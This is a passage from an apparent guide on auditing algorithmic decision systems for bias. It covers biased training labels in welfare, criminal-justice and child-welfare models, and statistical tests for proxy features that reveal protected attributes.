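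The training data were unrepresentative of Rotterdam's welfare recipients and tended to produce higher risk scores. Parents, women, young people and people with poor Dutch received higher scores. The journalists had no data on how often investigators found fraud in each group, so they couldn't test whether the higher scores matched recorded fraud, let alone actual fraud. The city's evaluation found that the model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

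Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The city told the journalists that internal assessments had found bias it couldn't eliminate. According to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The model's code included a script to check whether particular groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The script compared only scores, so it would not have checked how the city had chosen whom to investigate.

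*Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair model, Smart Check. The city revised the model after tests revealed bias, then piloted it on real applications. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. A live pilot is useful because it tests the model on the people it will actually score, whereas historical data may describe a different population. But a pilot that investigates only the people the model flags still produces selective labels.

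### Evidence that doesn't depend on suspicion

Random checks are the most direct remedy. If officials investigate people at random and the investigations are accurate, the share of cases they find in each group estimates that group's true rate. Researchers have used the US tax authority's audits of randomly selected returns to compare audit rates with actual underpayment. With 500 random checks in a large group and a true rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. For an outcome that affects 3 people in 1,000, the same 500 checks would find one or two cases, too few to compare groups. Random selection also doesn't correct for investigators who judge the same evidence more harshly in one group.

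Surveys can capture events that officials never recorded. Respondents to the 2019 US victimisation survey had reported only about two in five violent incidents to the police. Surveys that ask people about their own offences can also reveal gaps in enforcement. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. If drug offending is equal, it leads to arrest at least twice as often among Black people. But people may lie about their own offences, and studies of self-reported offending have mostly covered young people in particular places.

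A record that doesn't depend on the same officials can also help. A driver's phone can measure speed whether or not a police officer is watching. An auditor could compare those measurements with speeding tickets to test whether drivers of different races who speed equally often get tickets equally often. The phone data would need to come from a representative sample of drivers, and the comparison should account for where they drive and how fast.

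### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as the least biased measure of offending. Police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug offences, and the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report in surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this assumption with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The records describe offenders even when police made no arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often an offence led to an arrest.

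| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, a larger share of White people's offences than of Black people's led to an arrest, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of the gap came from where the offences happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so the statewide figures show a large racial gap.

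A model trained on Tennessee's arrests would underestimate how dangerous people in Memphis are. If two people each commit one assault after release, the one in Nashville has a 54% chance of a positive label and the one in Memphis has a 26% chance. Across the states, an average of 63% of aggravated assaults but only 29% of rapes led to an arrest, so a general model of violent re-arrest could also underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders.

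The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for the victim, the circumstances and the police agency. The size and even the direction of the estimated effect depended on which incidents they weighted most heavily. They offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in areas with more Black offenders: the police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data don't show which explanation is right and cover only crimes known to the police. Some of the variation may also come from agencies recording crimes differently. An auditor therefore has good reason to compare arrest rates by place and offence, but can't derive a single correction factor for race from this study.

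### COMPAS and hidden reoffending

The best-known dispute over whether an algorithm is biased also depends on arrest labels. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their recorded reoffending over the next two years. Among defendants with no recorded reoffence, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a recorded reoffence, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants as low risk.

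ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. This followed the definition used by Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS. A person who committed another crime but wasn't arrested was therefore counted as not having reoffended. If COMPAS had rated that person as high risk, the correct rating was counted as a false positive. The journalists also matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

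Northpointe disputed the analysis. Its defenders pointed out that people with the same score had similar re-arrest rates regardless of race, and that the AUC was about equal for both races. Those results depend on the same arrest records as the analysis, so neither side had measured whether COMPAS predicted crime fairly.

Fogliato and colleagues developed a sensitivity analysis for this situation. Instead of estimating how many offences the records miss, it calculates how far a conclusion could change if they missed a given number. In the simplest version, there are no false arrests, and the records are complete for Black defendants but miss H White reoffenders. The limits on the true error rates for White defendants are:

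(FP − H) / (FP + TN − H) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP / (FP + TN − H)

FN / (FN + TP + H) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + H) / (FN + TP + H)

FP, TN, FN and TP are the recorded numbers of false positives, true negatives, false negatives and true positives. The limits are for the extreme cases, where COMPAS rated all the hidden reoffenders as higher risk or all of them as low risk.

ProPublica's table has 349 false positives, 1,139 true negatives, 461 false negatives and 505 true positives among White defendants. Their recorded reoffending rate is 39%, compared with 51% for Black defendants. The rates would be equal if 296 of the White defendants recorded as not reoffending had in fact reoffended.

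| Error rate | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, with 296 hidden reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% | 4.4% to 29.3% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 36.5% to 60.0% |

Even if both races reoffended equally often, neither gap would close, and both would probably widen. COMPAS rated 52.3% of recorded White reoffenders as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of White defendants with no new arrest. If its rate for White reoffenders who were not rearrested fell between these two figures, the true gaps would be larger than the recorded ones. At 40%, for example, the White false positive rate would fall to 19.4% and the White false negative rate would rise to 50.6%.

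Findings of good calibration are more fragile. COMPAS passed a standard test of whether Black and White defendants with the same score had the same re-arrest rate. Fogliato and colleagues found that 20 hidden White reoffenders (people who reoffended but were not re-arrested), all with a score of 8, would be enough to make it fail. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, it would take 30 hidden reoffenders. They also built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. That apparent bias could disappear if 6.9% of White reoffenders had not been re-arrested.

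These results assume that the records miss more White than Black reoffenders, which is plausible for drug offences. The arrest study by Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite for robbery and assault, although Florida wasn't among its 16 states. The method can allow for missing offences in both groups, but the analyst has to choose a realistic range for each. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduced the limits with a more general computational method. It warns that unrealistic assumptions can make such an analysis "dangerously misleading". Arrest rates by offence and place are one source of realistic assumptions.

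### Labels chosen because they are easy to predict

Developers sometimes choose a label because a model can predict it well. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reviews a decade of work by the auditing organisation Eticas in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and names this practice as one of four recurring faults. The review found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across these regions.

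Their most detailed example is an audit, completed in 2020 but never released, of a Latin American government's system for identifying children whose rights are at risk. The system scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables. Its label was entry into a child-protection programme that separates a child from their family. The auditors examined five candidate labels and found that this one had been chosen because it was the easiest to predict, not because it was closest to the harm. Many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme because there are no places, a judge decides against separation, or the agency never hears of them.

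The system had an AUC of 0.94, but only about 3 children in 1,000 entered the programme. At the cut-off for alerts, the model identified 73% of them. The AUC and the 73% measure how well it predicted separation, so they can't be used to work out how many children in danger it missed. The auditors also found signs that the label reflected whom the agency already knew. Children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. Citizens received one at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, many of whom lacked the identity number that would connect them to official records.

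A published audit in the same review describes Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. Its training label is death in hospital, so a patient who deteriorates but survives because staff intervene counts as a negative case. This is an intervention effect. The review doesn't estimate how many patients this affected.

There is limited evidence that this fault is common. Most of it comes from one confidential audit that outsiders can't check, and Eticas is reviewing its own work while arguing that funders should require more audits. The child-welfare case is still valuable because the auditors had broad access to the data and could find out why the developers chose the label.

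A similar label in the United States has had a more independent test. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps call workers in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and it predicts whether a child will be removed from home. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes research, led by one of the tool's developers, that compared its scores with hospital records. Children with higher scores were more likely to need emergency or hospital treatment for an injury. This supports removal as a proxy for harm, since hospitals treat injuries whether or not the agency has investigated the family. To test for bias between groups, an auditor would also need to check that children with the same score had similar injury rates in each group, and that their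 families were equally likely to take an injured child to hospital.

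## Looking for label bias inside the dataset itself

An auditor often has only the training data, with no blood tests, random checks or surveys to compare it with. In the two-group example, the records list 18% of group A and 12% of group B as in need, because 20% of each group needs care but the records capture 90% of those people in A and 60% in B. The recorded rates would be the same if 20% of A and 13.3% of B needed care and the records captured 90% of them in both groups. Any statistic computed from the recorded rates has the same value in both scenarios, so it cannot distinguish them, however large the dataset. Statisticians say that the true rates are not identifiable.

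*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) describes the same problem in medicine. Doctors diagnose only about a quarter of cases of intimate partner violence, so a low recorded rate in a group may mean that the violence is rare or that doctors usually miss it.

Adding features doesn't solve this. Suppose a quarter of each group has severe symptoms and the rest have mild ones:

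| | Severe symptoms | Mild symptoms | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate, A | 45% | 9% | 18% |
| Recorded rate, B | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Need in A, if the records capture 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Need in B, if the records capture 60% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Need in B, if the records capture 90% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Dividing B's recorded rates by 60% gives the same need as in A at each level of symptoms, and dividing them by 90% gives a third less than in A. Both are possible, and adding more features wouldn't show which is right.

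### Adding an assumption

To get further, the auditor has to assume something about the truth. Shanmugam and Pierson's method, PURPLE, makes three assumptions. The records contain no false positives. Within a group, everyone with the condition has the same chance of a diagnosis. And people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to. It follows that:

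recorded rate (symptoms, group) = true rate (symptoms) × capture rate (group)

In the table, A's recorded rate is 1.5 times B's at both levels of symptoms. PURPLE attributes this constant factor to recording, so it estimates that need is equal in the two groups. Now suppose only 8.3% of B had severe symptoms and B's recorded rates were 45% and 9%, the same as A's. B's overall recorded rate would still be 12%, but PURPLE would estimate that recording was equal and that need in B was two-thirds of need in A. The method can estimate only the ratio of need between groups, because halving every true rate and doubling the share of cases recorded would leave the records unchanged.

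An auditor can check the assumptions by comparing the formula's fit with that of a model free to treat each group differently, and by testing whether the predicted rates match the recorded rates in each group. Failing either check means that at least one assumption is wrong, but passing both proves little, as Shanmugam and Pierson acknowledge. If B really had a third less need at each level of symptoms, the table would pass both checks and PURPLE would still report equal need. More generally, if the group with more need overall also has more need among people with the same symptoms, the method understates the disparity.

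The researchers applied PURPLE to records of adult women admitted to a hospital from its emergency department. They estimated that partner violence was about twice as common among legally unmarried women as among married women, which agrees with earlier research. However, the "symptoms" in these records are diagnosis codes. If doctors record some women's injuries less fully, those women can appear healthier than they are.

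Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, ask instead which explanations the records can rule out. They assume that errors in the labels depend only on a person's group and true label. Here is one of their invented datasets, with the share of positive labels at each level of education:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
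| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Under the assumption about errors, men and women cannot have the same true rate. The recorded rate among men with doctorates is 100%, which would be impossible if the records missed some of the men's true positives. The rate among men with bachelor's degrees is 0%, which would be impossible if the men's records contained false positives. The men's labels must therefore be right, and their true rate is 71%. Among women with doctorates, the recorded rate is 67%, so the records include at least two-thirds of the women's true positives. The women's overall recorded rate is 27%, so their true rate is at most 27% / 0.667 = 41%.

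Although the data rule out one form of equality, men and women with the same degree could still have equal true rates. The women's recorded rates are two-thirds of the men's at every level, as they would be if the records missed a third of women's true positives. The data don't prove this equality, because women with these degrees might really have a lower rate.

This reasoning works only if some people's labels are nearly certain. In the table of symptoms, the highest recorded rate is 45%, so the same calculation only narrows the true rate to between 10% and 40% in A and between 6% and 40% in B. Favier and colleagues also prove that if some people are missing from the data entirely, at rates that depend on their group and true outcome, no dataset can rule out that the groups' true rates are equal. Their tests also require the exact recorded rate for every combination of features, which an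 auditor can only estimate.

Other methods require more assumptions. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a formula for the amount of bias in the labels, but it assumes that an unbiased labeling rule exists and that a possibly biased person has distorted it. If "unbiased" means equal rates, the whole gap between 18% and 12% counts as bias by definition. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers on such methods often admit that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. It adds that methods based on causal diagrams depend heavily on the analyst's diagram, which data usually can't confirm.

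### Flipping labels on purpose

Ceccon and colleagues try to detect label bias from its possible effects on a model's performance. Their Data Bias Profile describes a dataset with three numbers: the difference in group size, the AUC of a model that predicts the protected attribute from the features, and the separation difference, which they use to test for label bias.

The table below shows their results from flipping the disadvantaged group's positive labels. The gap is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, measured on unflipped test labels and averaged over ten runs.

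| Dataset and positive label | Disadvantaged group | AUC for predicting the group | Gap, no flips | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994 US census): income above $50,000 | Women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH chest X-rays: disease present | Women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS: no recorded reoffence | Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
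| Folktables (US census survey): employed | People who aren't White | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels more than doubled the gap on Adult and created one on the X-rays. On COMPAS and Folktables, even flipping every positive label had no statistically significant effect on the gap.

The true positive rates for each group explain the difference. With 20% of labels flipped, the rate on Adult fell from 53% to 40% for women and stayed at 61% for men. On COMPAS it fell from 68% to 55% for Black defendants, but also from 85% to 76% for White defendants. A model trained on features that are strong proxies for group membership learns to give lower scores to the disadvantaged group alone, whereas with weak proxies it lowers the scores of everyone who resembles the people with flipped labels, whatever their group. The gap between groups can then stay stable while the model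 gets much worse for both. With every positive label flipped, the COMPAS model identified only 7% of Black and 22% of White defendants who had no recorded reoffence.

Ceccon and colleagues confirmed the role of proxies by removing the strongest ones from Adult and Folktables, one at a time. As the remaining proxies got weaker, flipping more labels widened the gap less.

Collecting more data from the disadvantaged group doesn't necessarily help if the labels are biased. Leaving women out of the Adult dataset's training data widened the gap by 0.13 when their labels were unaltered, but made almost no difference when 20% of their positive labels had been flipped to negative.

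### The separation difference

An auditor normally has no clean test labels, so the separation difference uses the suspect labels for both training and testing. Let AUC(A) be the model's AUC within the advantaged group and AUC(B) its AUC within the disadvantaged group. Let xAUC(A, B) be the chance that the model ranks a random positive case from A above a random negative case from B, and xAUC(B, A) the reverse. Then:

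separation difference = ½ × {[xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A)] + [AUC(A) − AUC(B)]}

The idea is that wrong labels make positive and negative cases in group B harder to separate. For errors that don't depend on the features, *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives a formula from which the size of this effect follows:

measured AUC − 0.5 = (p − q) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Here p is the share of recorded positives that are truly positive, and q is the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive. With perfect labels, p is 1 and q is 0. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) uses the same two shares to describe how noisy a set of labels is.

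In the two-group example, p is 1 in both groups, and q is 2.4% in A (20 of 820 people) and 9.1% in B (80 of 880). A model with a true AUC of 0.80 in both groups would have a measured AUC of 0.79 in A and 0.77 in B. The records miss 40% of the need in B, but within the groups this shows up only as a 0.02 difference in measured AUC.

Random errors of this kind do little harm to the ranking. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that they mainly distort the evaluation. In its example from nuclear physics, a classifier separated particles much more accurately than it appeared to when scored against the contaminated test labels.

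Comparisons across groups can produce a stronger signal. In the table of symptoms, if the features reveal group membership so that the model's scores equal the recorded rates of 45%, 30%, 9% and 6%, a recorded positive from A outranks a recorded negative from B 92.5% of the time, but a recorded positive from B outranks a recorded negative from A only 52.0% of the time. The AUC is 0.729 within A and 0.713 within B. The differences within these two pairs are 0.405 and 0.016, so the separation difference is ½ × (0.405 + 0.016) = 0.21.

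The separation difference of 0.21 looks like a successful detection if the records miss more of the need in B. But the table also fits records that are equally complete in both groups, with less need in B, and then the difference is a false alarm. If the features didn't reveal the group, and everyone with severe symptoms got the same score, the difference would be zero under both explanations.

Ceccon and colleagues found that the measure rose on nearly every dataset as they flipped more labels, but the rise was barely noticeable on COMPAS. Weak proxies may be part of the reason, although the measure did rise on Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak.

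These tests show that the measure often responds to added bias, but not that a high value means an unaltered dataset is biased. When the researchers compared married and unmarried people in the original Adult data, the profile indicated considerable label bias. Incomes there were above $50,000 for 44.5% of married people and 6.7% of unmarried people. Differences in age and working hours could produce a large gap even if every income were recorded correctly. The researchers acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data about groups that really differ. They also give no threshold for a worrying value, so an auditor can use the profile to compare datasets but not to decide whether a single dataset is acceptable.

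### Tracing errors back to training labels

Influence functions examine individual labels instead of averages. They estimate how a model's error on one case would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. An auditor could find out by retraining the model without each example in turn, but this would take far too long for a large dataset. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, use an approximation:

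influence of training example j on test case k = −∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j)

L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. ∇L lists how quickly the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained model, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. A positive result means that giving the training example more weight would increase the loss on the test case. For instance, a handwritten 9 labeled "4" tends to make the model misread similar 9s.

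The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect labels.
2. Find the test cases that it gets wrong.
3. Calculate the influence of every training example on each of those cases.
4. Average the results for each training example, and inspect the labels with the highest scores.

The researchers first tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept only the 4s and 9s, nearly 12,000 training images, and changed the label of a random 20% of the 9s to "4". At one cut-off, the influence scores flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones, or roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones. Someone checking the flagged images would therefore have spent little time on correct labels.

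The results were much weaker on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. These labels again tended to have higher influence scores, but many correct labels scored highly too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. Fewer than two would be expected by chance, but a single X-ray is weak evidence. Some of the other harmful images contained odd patterns or artefacts.

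The size of the model may be part of the problem. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, and this network had 11 million, so the researchers calculated it for the last layer only. They also suggest that the network may not have fully learned the complex structures in the X-rays.

Neither experiment compared groups of people. On MNIST, the digit 9 stood in for a disadvantaged group. To find label bias, an auditor would also have to check whether the suspicious labels were concentrated in one group, and then have someone examine them. The method needs trustworthy test labels because it starts from the model's mistakes. If the test labels have the same bias, a correct prediction can count as a mistake, and the method will then flag the training examples that led the model to the right answer.

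### Biased labels that are easy to predict

In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues write that "no basic checks" will reveal that an algorithm is predicting the wrong target. The separation difference and influence functions are more elaborate than basic checks, but the experiments testing them don't refute this claim, because both teams flipped labels at random. Random flips give different labels to people with the same features, which makes the labels harder to predict and individual errors easier to spot.

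Bias that the features can predict may leave no such trace. Suppose the records miss exactly those people in need who live far from a clinic, who make up 10% of those in need in A and 40% in B. If the features include distance and a test result that reveals the illness, a model can reproduce the records perfectly. Every AUC in the formula is then 1 and the separation difference is zero, although the records miss four times as large a share of people in need in B as in A. Influence functions would not reveal the bias either, because the model makes no mistakes on test cases whose labels have the same bias.

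Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyse label errors whose frequency varies with the features. They prove that a ranking learned from the recorded labels can still be right if, among other conditions, errors are most common in borderline cases and rarest in clear ones. That condition is plausible when people label blurry images. It fails when distance from a clinic decides whose illness gets recorded, because the model then ranks a very sick person who lives far away below a mildly sick person who lives nearby.

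Spending is a biased label of this predictable kind. The care-management algorithm was no less accurate for Black patients, and the individual labels weren't wrong. A radiologist can look again at a suspicious X-ray and correct its label, but an auditor who checked a suspicious medical bill would probably find that the hospital had recorded the right amount.

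## Finding features that reveal a protected attribute

Proxy features are easier to find than biased labels because an auditor who knows each person's group can test how well the features predict it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) calls this predictive power proxy capacity and distinguishes it from proxy use, which depends on whether a model relies on what its features reveal.

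US lenders have screened features for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how they do it. Most firms first read through the list of features for protected attributes and for anything without an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They then look for features that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many sort features into three lists: green for those with a defensible relationship to credit, yellow for those that need more analysis, and red for those that may not enter a model. Regulators have not specified a measure or cut-off, so firms have had to choose their own.

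### Measuring one feature at a time

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. Cramér's V compares categories instead, and runs from 0 to 1:

V = √[χ² / (n × (k − 1))]

Here n is the number of people, and k is the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer. To get χ², the auditor takes each combination of categories, squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected if the variables were unrelated, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results.

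Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The sum covers every combination of a feature value x and a group z:

MI = Σ P(x, z) × ln[P(x, z) / (P(x) × P(z))]

In the city where 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B in the south, the four combinations of group and area contain 800, 200, 200 and 800 people. If area and group were unrelated, each would contain 500. χ² is therefore 4 × 300² / 500 = 720, and V is √(720 / 2,000) = 0.6, the same as the correlation. Mutual information is 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a perfect copy of the group column.

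The highest possible mutual information score depends on the sizes of the groups, so scores are easy to misread. Weerts and colleagues calculated scores for the 48,842 people in the Adult dataset. The feature with the highest score for sex was "relationship" (a person's relationship to the householder), at 0.271, and the highest for race was country of birth, at 0.094. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but a perfect copy of the sex column would score only 0.64 in these data, so relationship provides 43% of the information needed to identify a person's sex.

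A table of counts shows which categories reveal a person's sex. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one are men, and of the 2,331 listed as wives, all but three are women. The other categories, such as "own child", contain many people of both sexes. Mutual information averages over all the categories, so it partly hides how well "husband" and "wife" predict sex.

Weerts and colleagues describe a similar problem with marital status in countries where same-sex couples can't marry. Nearly all gay people there would be in the "never married" category, but straight people would be in every category, so the overall association between marital status and sexual orientation would be weak.

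### Predicting the group from all the features

A more powerful screen is to train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features together. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed this in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* for auditors who can see a company's data but not its algorithm. If the best classifier can't tell the groups apart, no decision rule based on those features can treat the groups very differently.

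They scored the classifier by its balanced error rate:

BER = ½ × (share of A classified as B + share of B classified as A)

A rate of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 is perfect. The researchers connected this rate to a US rule of thumb for hiring, under which a process has a disparate impact if one group's selection rate is 80% or less of the other's. Suppose an employer hires 50% of group A and 40% of group B, which is exactly 80%. Someone who knew only the hiring decisions could guess that everyone hired belonged to A and everyone rejected belonged to B. The guess would be wrong for 50% of A and 40% of B, a balanced error rate of 0.45. If the best possible classifier has a higher error rate than this, no rule using the same features can hire 40% of B and have a disparate impact. For any selection rate β in the disadvantaged group, the threshold is:

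BER threshold = ½ − β/8

The guarantee holds only for the best possible classifier, so a poor one can wrongly clear a dataset. Feldman and colleagues point out that better classifiers make the test more sensitive, so progress that helps models find subtle proxies also helps auditors find them.

The test is weakest for very selective decisions. If a programme accepts 2% of A and 1% of B, it accepts B at half the rate of A, but guessing people's groups from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of (98% + 1%) / 2 = 0.495. An auditor would need a very large sample to distinguish that from 0.5. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a classifier's balanced error rate can be arbitrarily close to 0.5 however severe its disparate impact.

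Feldman and colleagues progressively removed the differences between groups in three datasets and checked whether the test cleared the data too early, which happened only in a few borderline cases. However, they had first dropped every feature with unordered categories, which would include the relationship column in the Adult data.

Ceccon and colleagues use AUC to score the same kind of classifier. Besides the results for Adult and COMPAS, they report an AUC of 0.98 for predicting ethnicity in a dataset on violent-crime rates and 0.79 for predicting whether German loan applicants were aged 25 or under.

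A high AUC shows that the features together contain a lot of information about the group. It doesn't identify which features are responsible or show that a model trained to predict something else will use that information.

A low AUC is harder to interpret. The classifier may have been too simple, so Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one that will make the decisions. AUC also averages over all pairs of people. If a feature identifies 2% of a group with certainty and reveals nothing about anyone else, the AUC is only 0.51, but a model could still treat that 2% differently.

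### Proxies made of several features

A simple proxy is one feature that reveals a group, while a complex proxy is a set of features that reveals it in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a former boys' school that now admits girls. Attending the school doesn't prove that someone is male, because many graduates are female, but attending it and being above a certain age does.

In the extreme case, two features together reveal the protected attribute exactly, though neither reveals anything alone. Suppose a factory has two sites and two shifts. Everyone in group A works mornings in the north or evenings in the south, and everyone in group B works the reverse, with equal numbers in each combination. Correlation, mutual information and Cramér's V with group membership are all zero for site and for shift. A logistic regression that only adds the separate effects of site and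 shift would have an AUC of 0.5, while a decision tree, which can combine them, would reach 1.

Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible as features are added, because d features form 2ᵈ − 1 sets. The 315 inputs of Rotterdam's welfare model form 49,455 pairs, about 5.2 million sets of three, and more than 10⁹⁴ sets in total. Testing several protected attributes, or subgroups such as older women, multiplies the work. Weerts and colleagues suggest search methods that extend only the most promising combinations. Such a search would probably find the former boys' school, because attendance is already associated with being male, but it could miss the factory, where neither feature looks promising at first. Training a classifier on all the features avoids listing the combinations, but an auditor then has to work out which ones it used.

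This limitation affected an audit of Upstart, a US online lending marketplace. Upstart agreed to independent monitoring after civil-rights and borrower groups raised concerns about its use of educational data. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) concluded that the model's inputs, "standing alone", did not appear to be meaningful predictors of race or national origin. But the model also combined inputs during training, and Relman Colfax, the monitor, couldn't rule out that these combinations acted as proxies because it had no way to test them. It suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its complex model against those of a more interpretable one.

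### The most revealing part of a feature

AUC's other weakness is that it tends to miss small parts of a feature that reveal a lot about the protected attribute. Sharma's distributional proxy test addresses this. Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research, has applied for patents on some of the methods, and has a commercial interest in them.

The test examines one feature and one group at a time:

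1. Divide the feature into regions. Each category of a categorical feature is a region. For a numerical feature, the regions can be tenths of the population, ordered by value.
2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region.
3. Take the highest share, κ̂ (kappa-hat).
4. Compare κ̂ with a threshold, T. If it is at least as high, the feature counts as a proxy for that group.

A fixed threshold such as 95% would make a revealing feature much less likely to count as a proxy for a small group than for a large one. If a group makes up half the population, the odds of membership start at 1 to 1. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the region has to multiply the odds by 19. If the group makes up 3% of the population, the region has to multiply the odds by 614.

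Sharma fixes the strength of evidence instead. B, the Bayes factor, is how many times likelier a member of the group is than a non-member to fall in the region. Bayes' rule states that the odds of membership inside the region equal B times the odds in the whole population. If π is the group's share of the population, this gives:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

For B = 19 and π = 0.2, T = 3.8 / (0.8 + 3.8) = 0.826, so group members must make up at least 82.6% of a region.

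| Group's share of population | B needed to reach a fixed 95% | T when B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 76 | 82.6% |
| 50% | 19 | 95.0% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

Sharma compared κ̂ with older measures on artificial data, using 10,000 records and a group that made up 20% of them. One feature was a smooth ramp, with the group's share rising steadily as the value rose. Another had a local pocket, a tenth of the population near the middle of the range where group members were concentrated. The third was a yes-or-no feature with a rare "yes" that applied to 1% of people, most of them group members. These are the average results at the strongest level of association, which corresponds to B = 100:

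| Feature | κ̂ | Mutual information | Cramér's V | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.95 | 0.315 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.147 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The local pocket scored 0.91 on the new statistic but only 0.52 on AUC. This comparison is a little unfair because Sharma calculated AUC by ranking people by the feature's raw value, without training a classifier. The pocket is in the middle of the feature's range, so the ranking puts about as many non-members above it as below. A decision tree that isolated the pocket would reach an AUC of about 0.74. Cramér's V and mutual information also responded to the pocket.

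The rare value is better evidence for the new test. Even a perfect classifier would have an AUC of only about 0.52, because the feature gives almost no information about the other 99% of people.

The new test can also miss proxies. When Sharma planted a pocket with a strength of exactly 19, κ̂ averaged 0.78, below the threshold of 0.826. One likely reason is that the regions' boundaries didn't quite match the pocket's, so some of its members fell into a neighbouring region. Overlapping regions would reduce this problem but require many more comparisons.

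On the Adult data, with B = 19, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. Only 14% of the women in the data are listed as wives, so "wife" alone has an AUC of 0.57 for predicting sex. The test also flagged private household service, an occupation in which 94% of the 242 workers were women.

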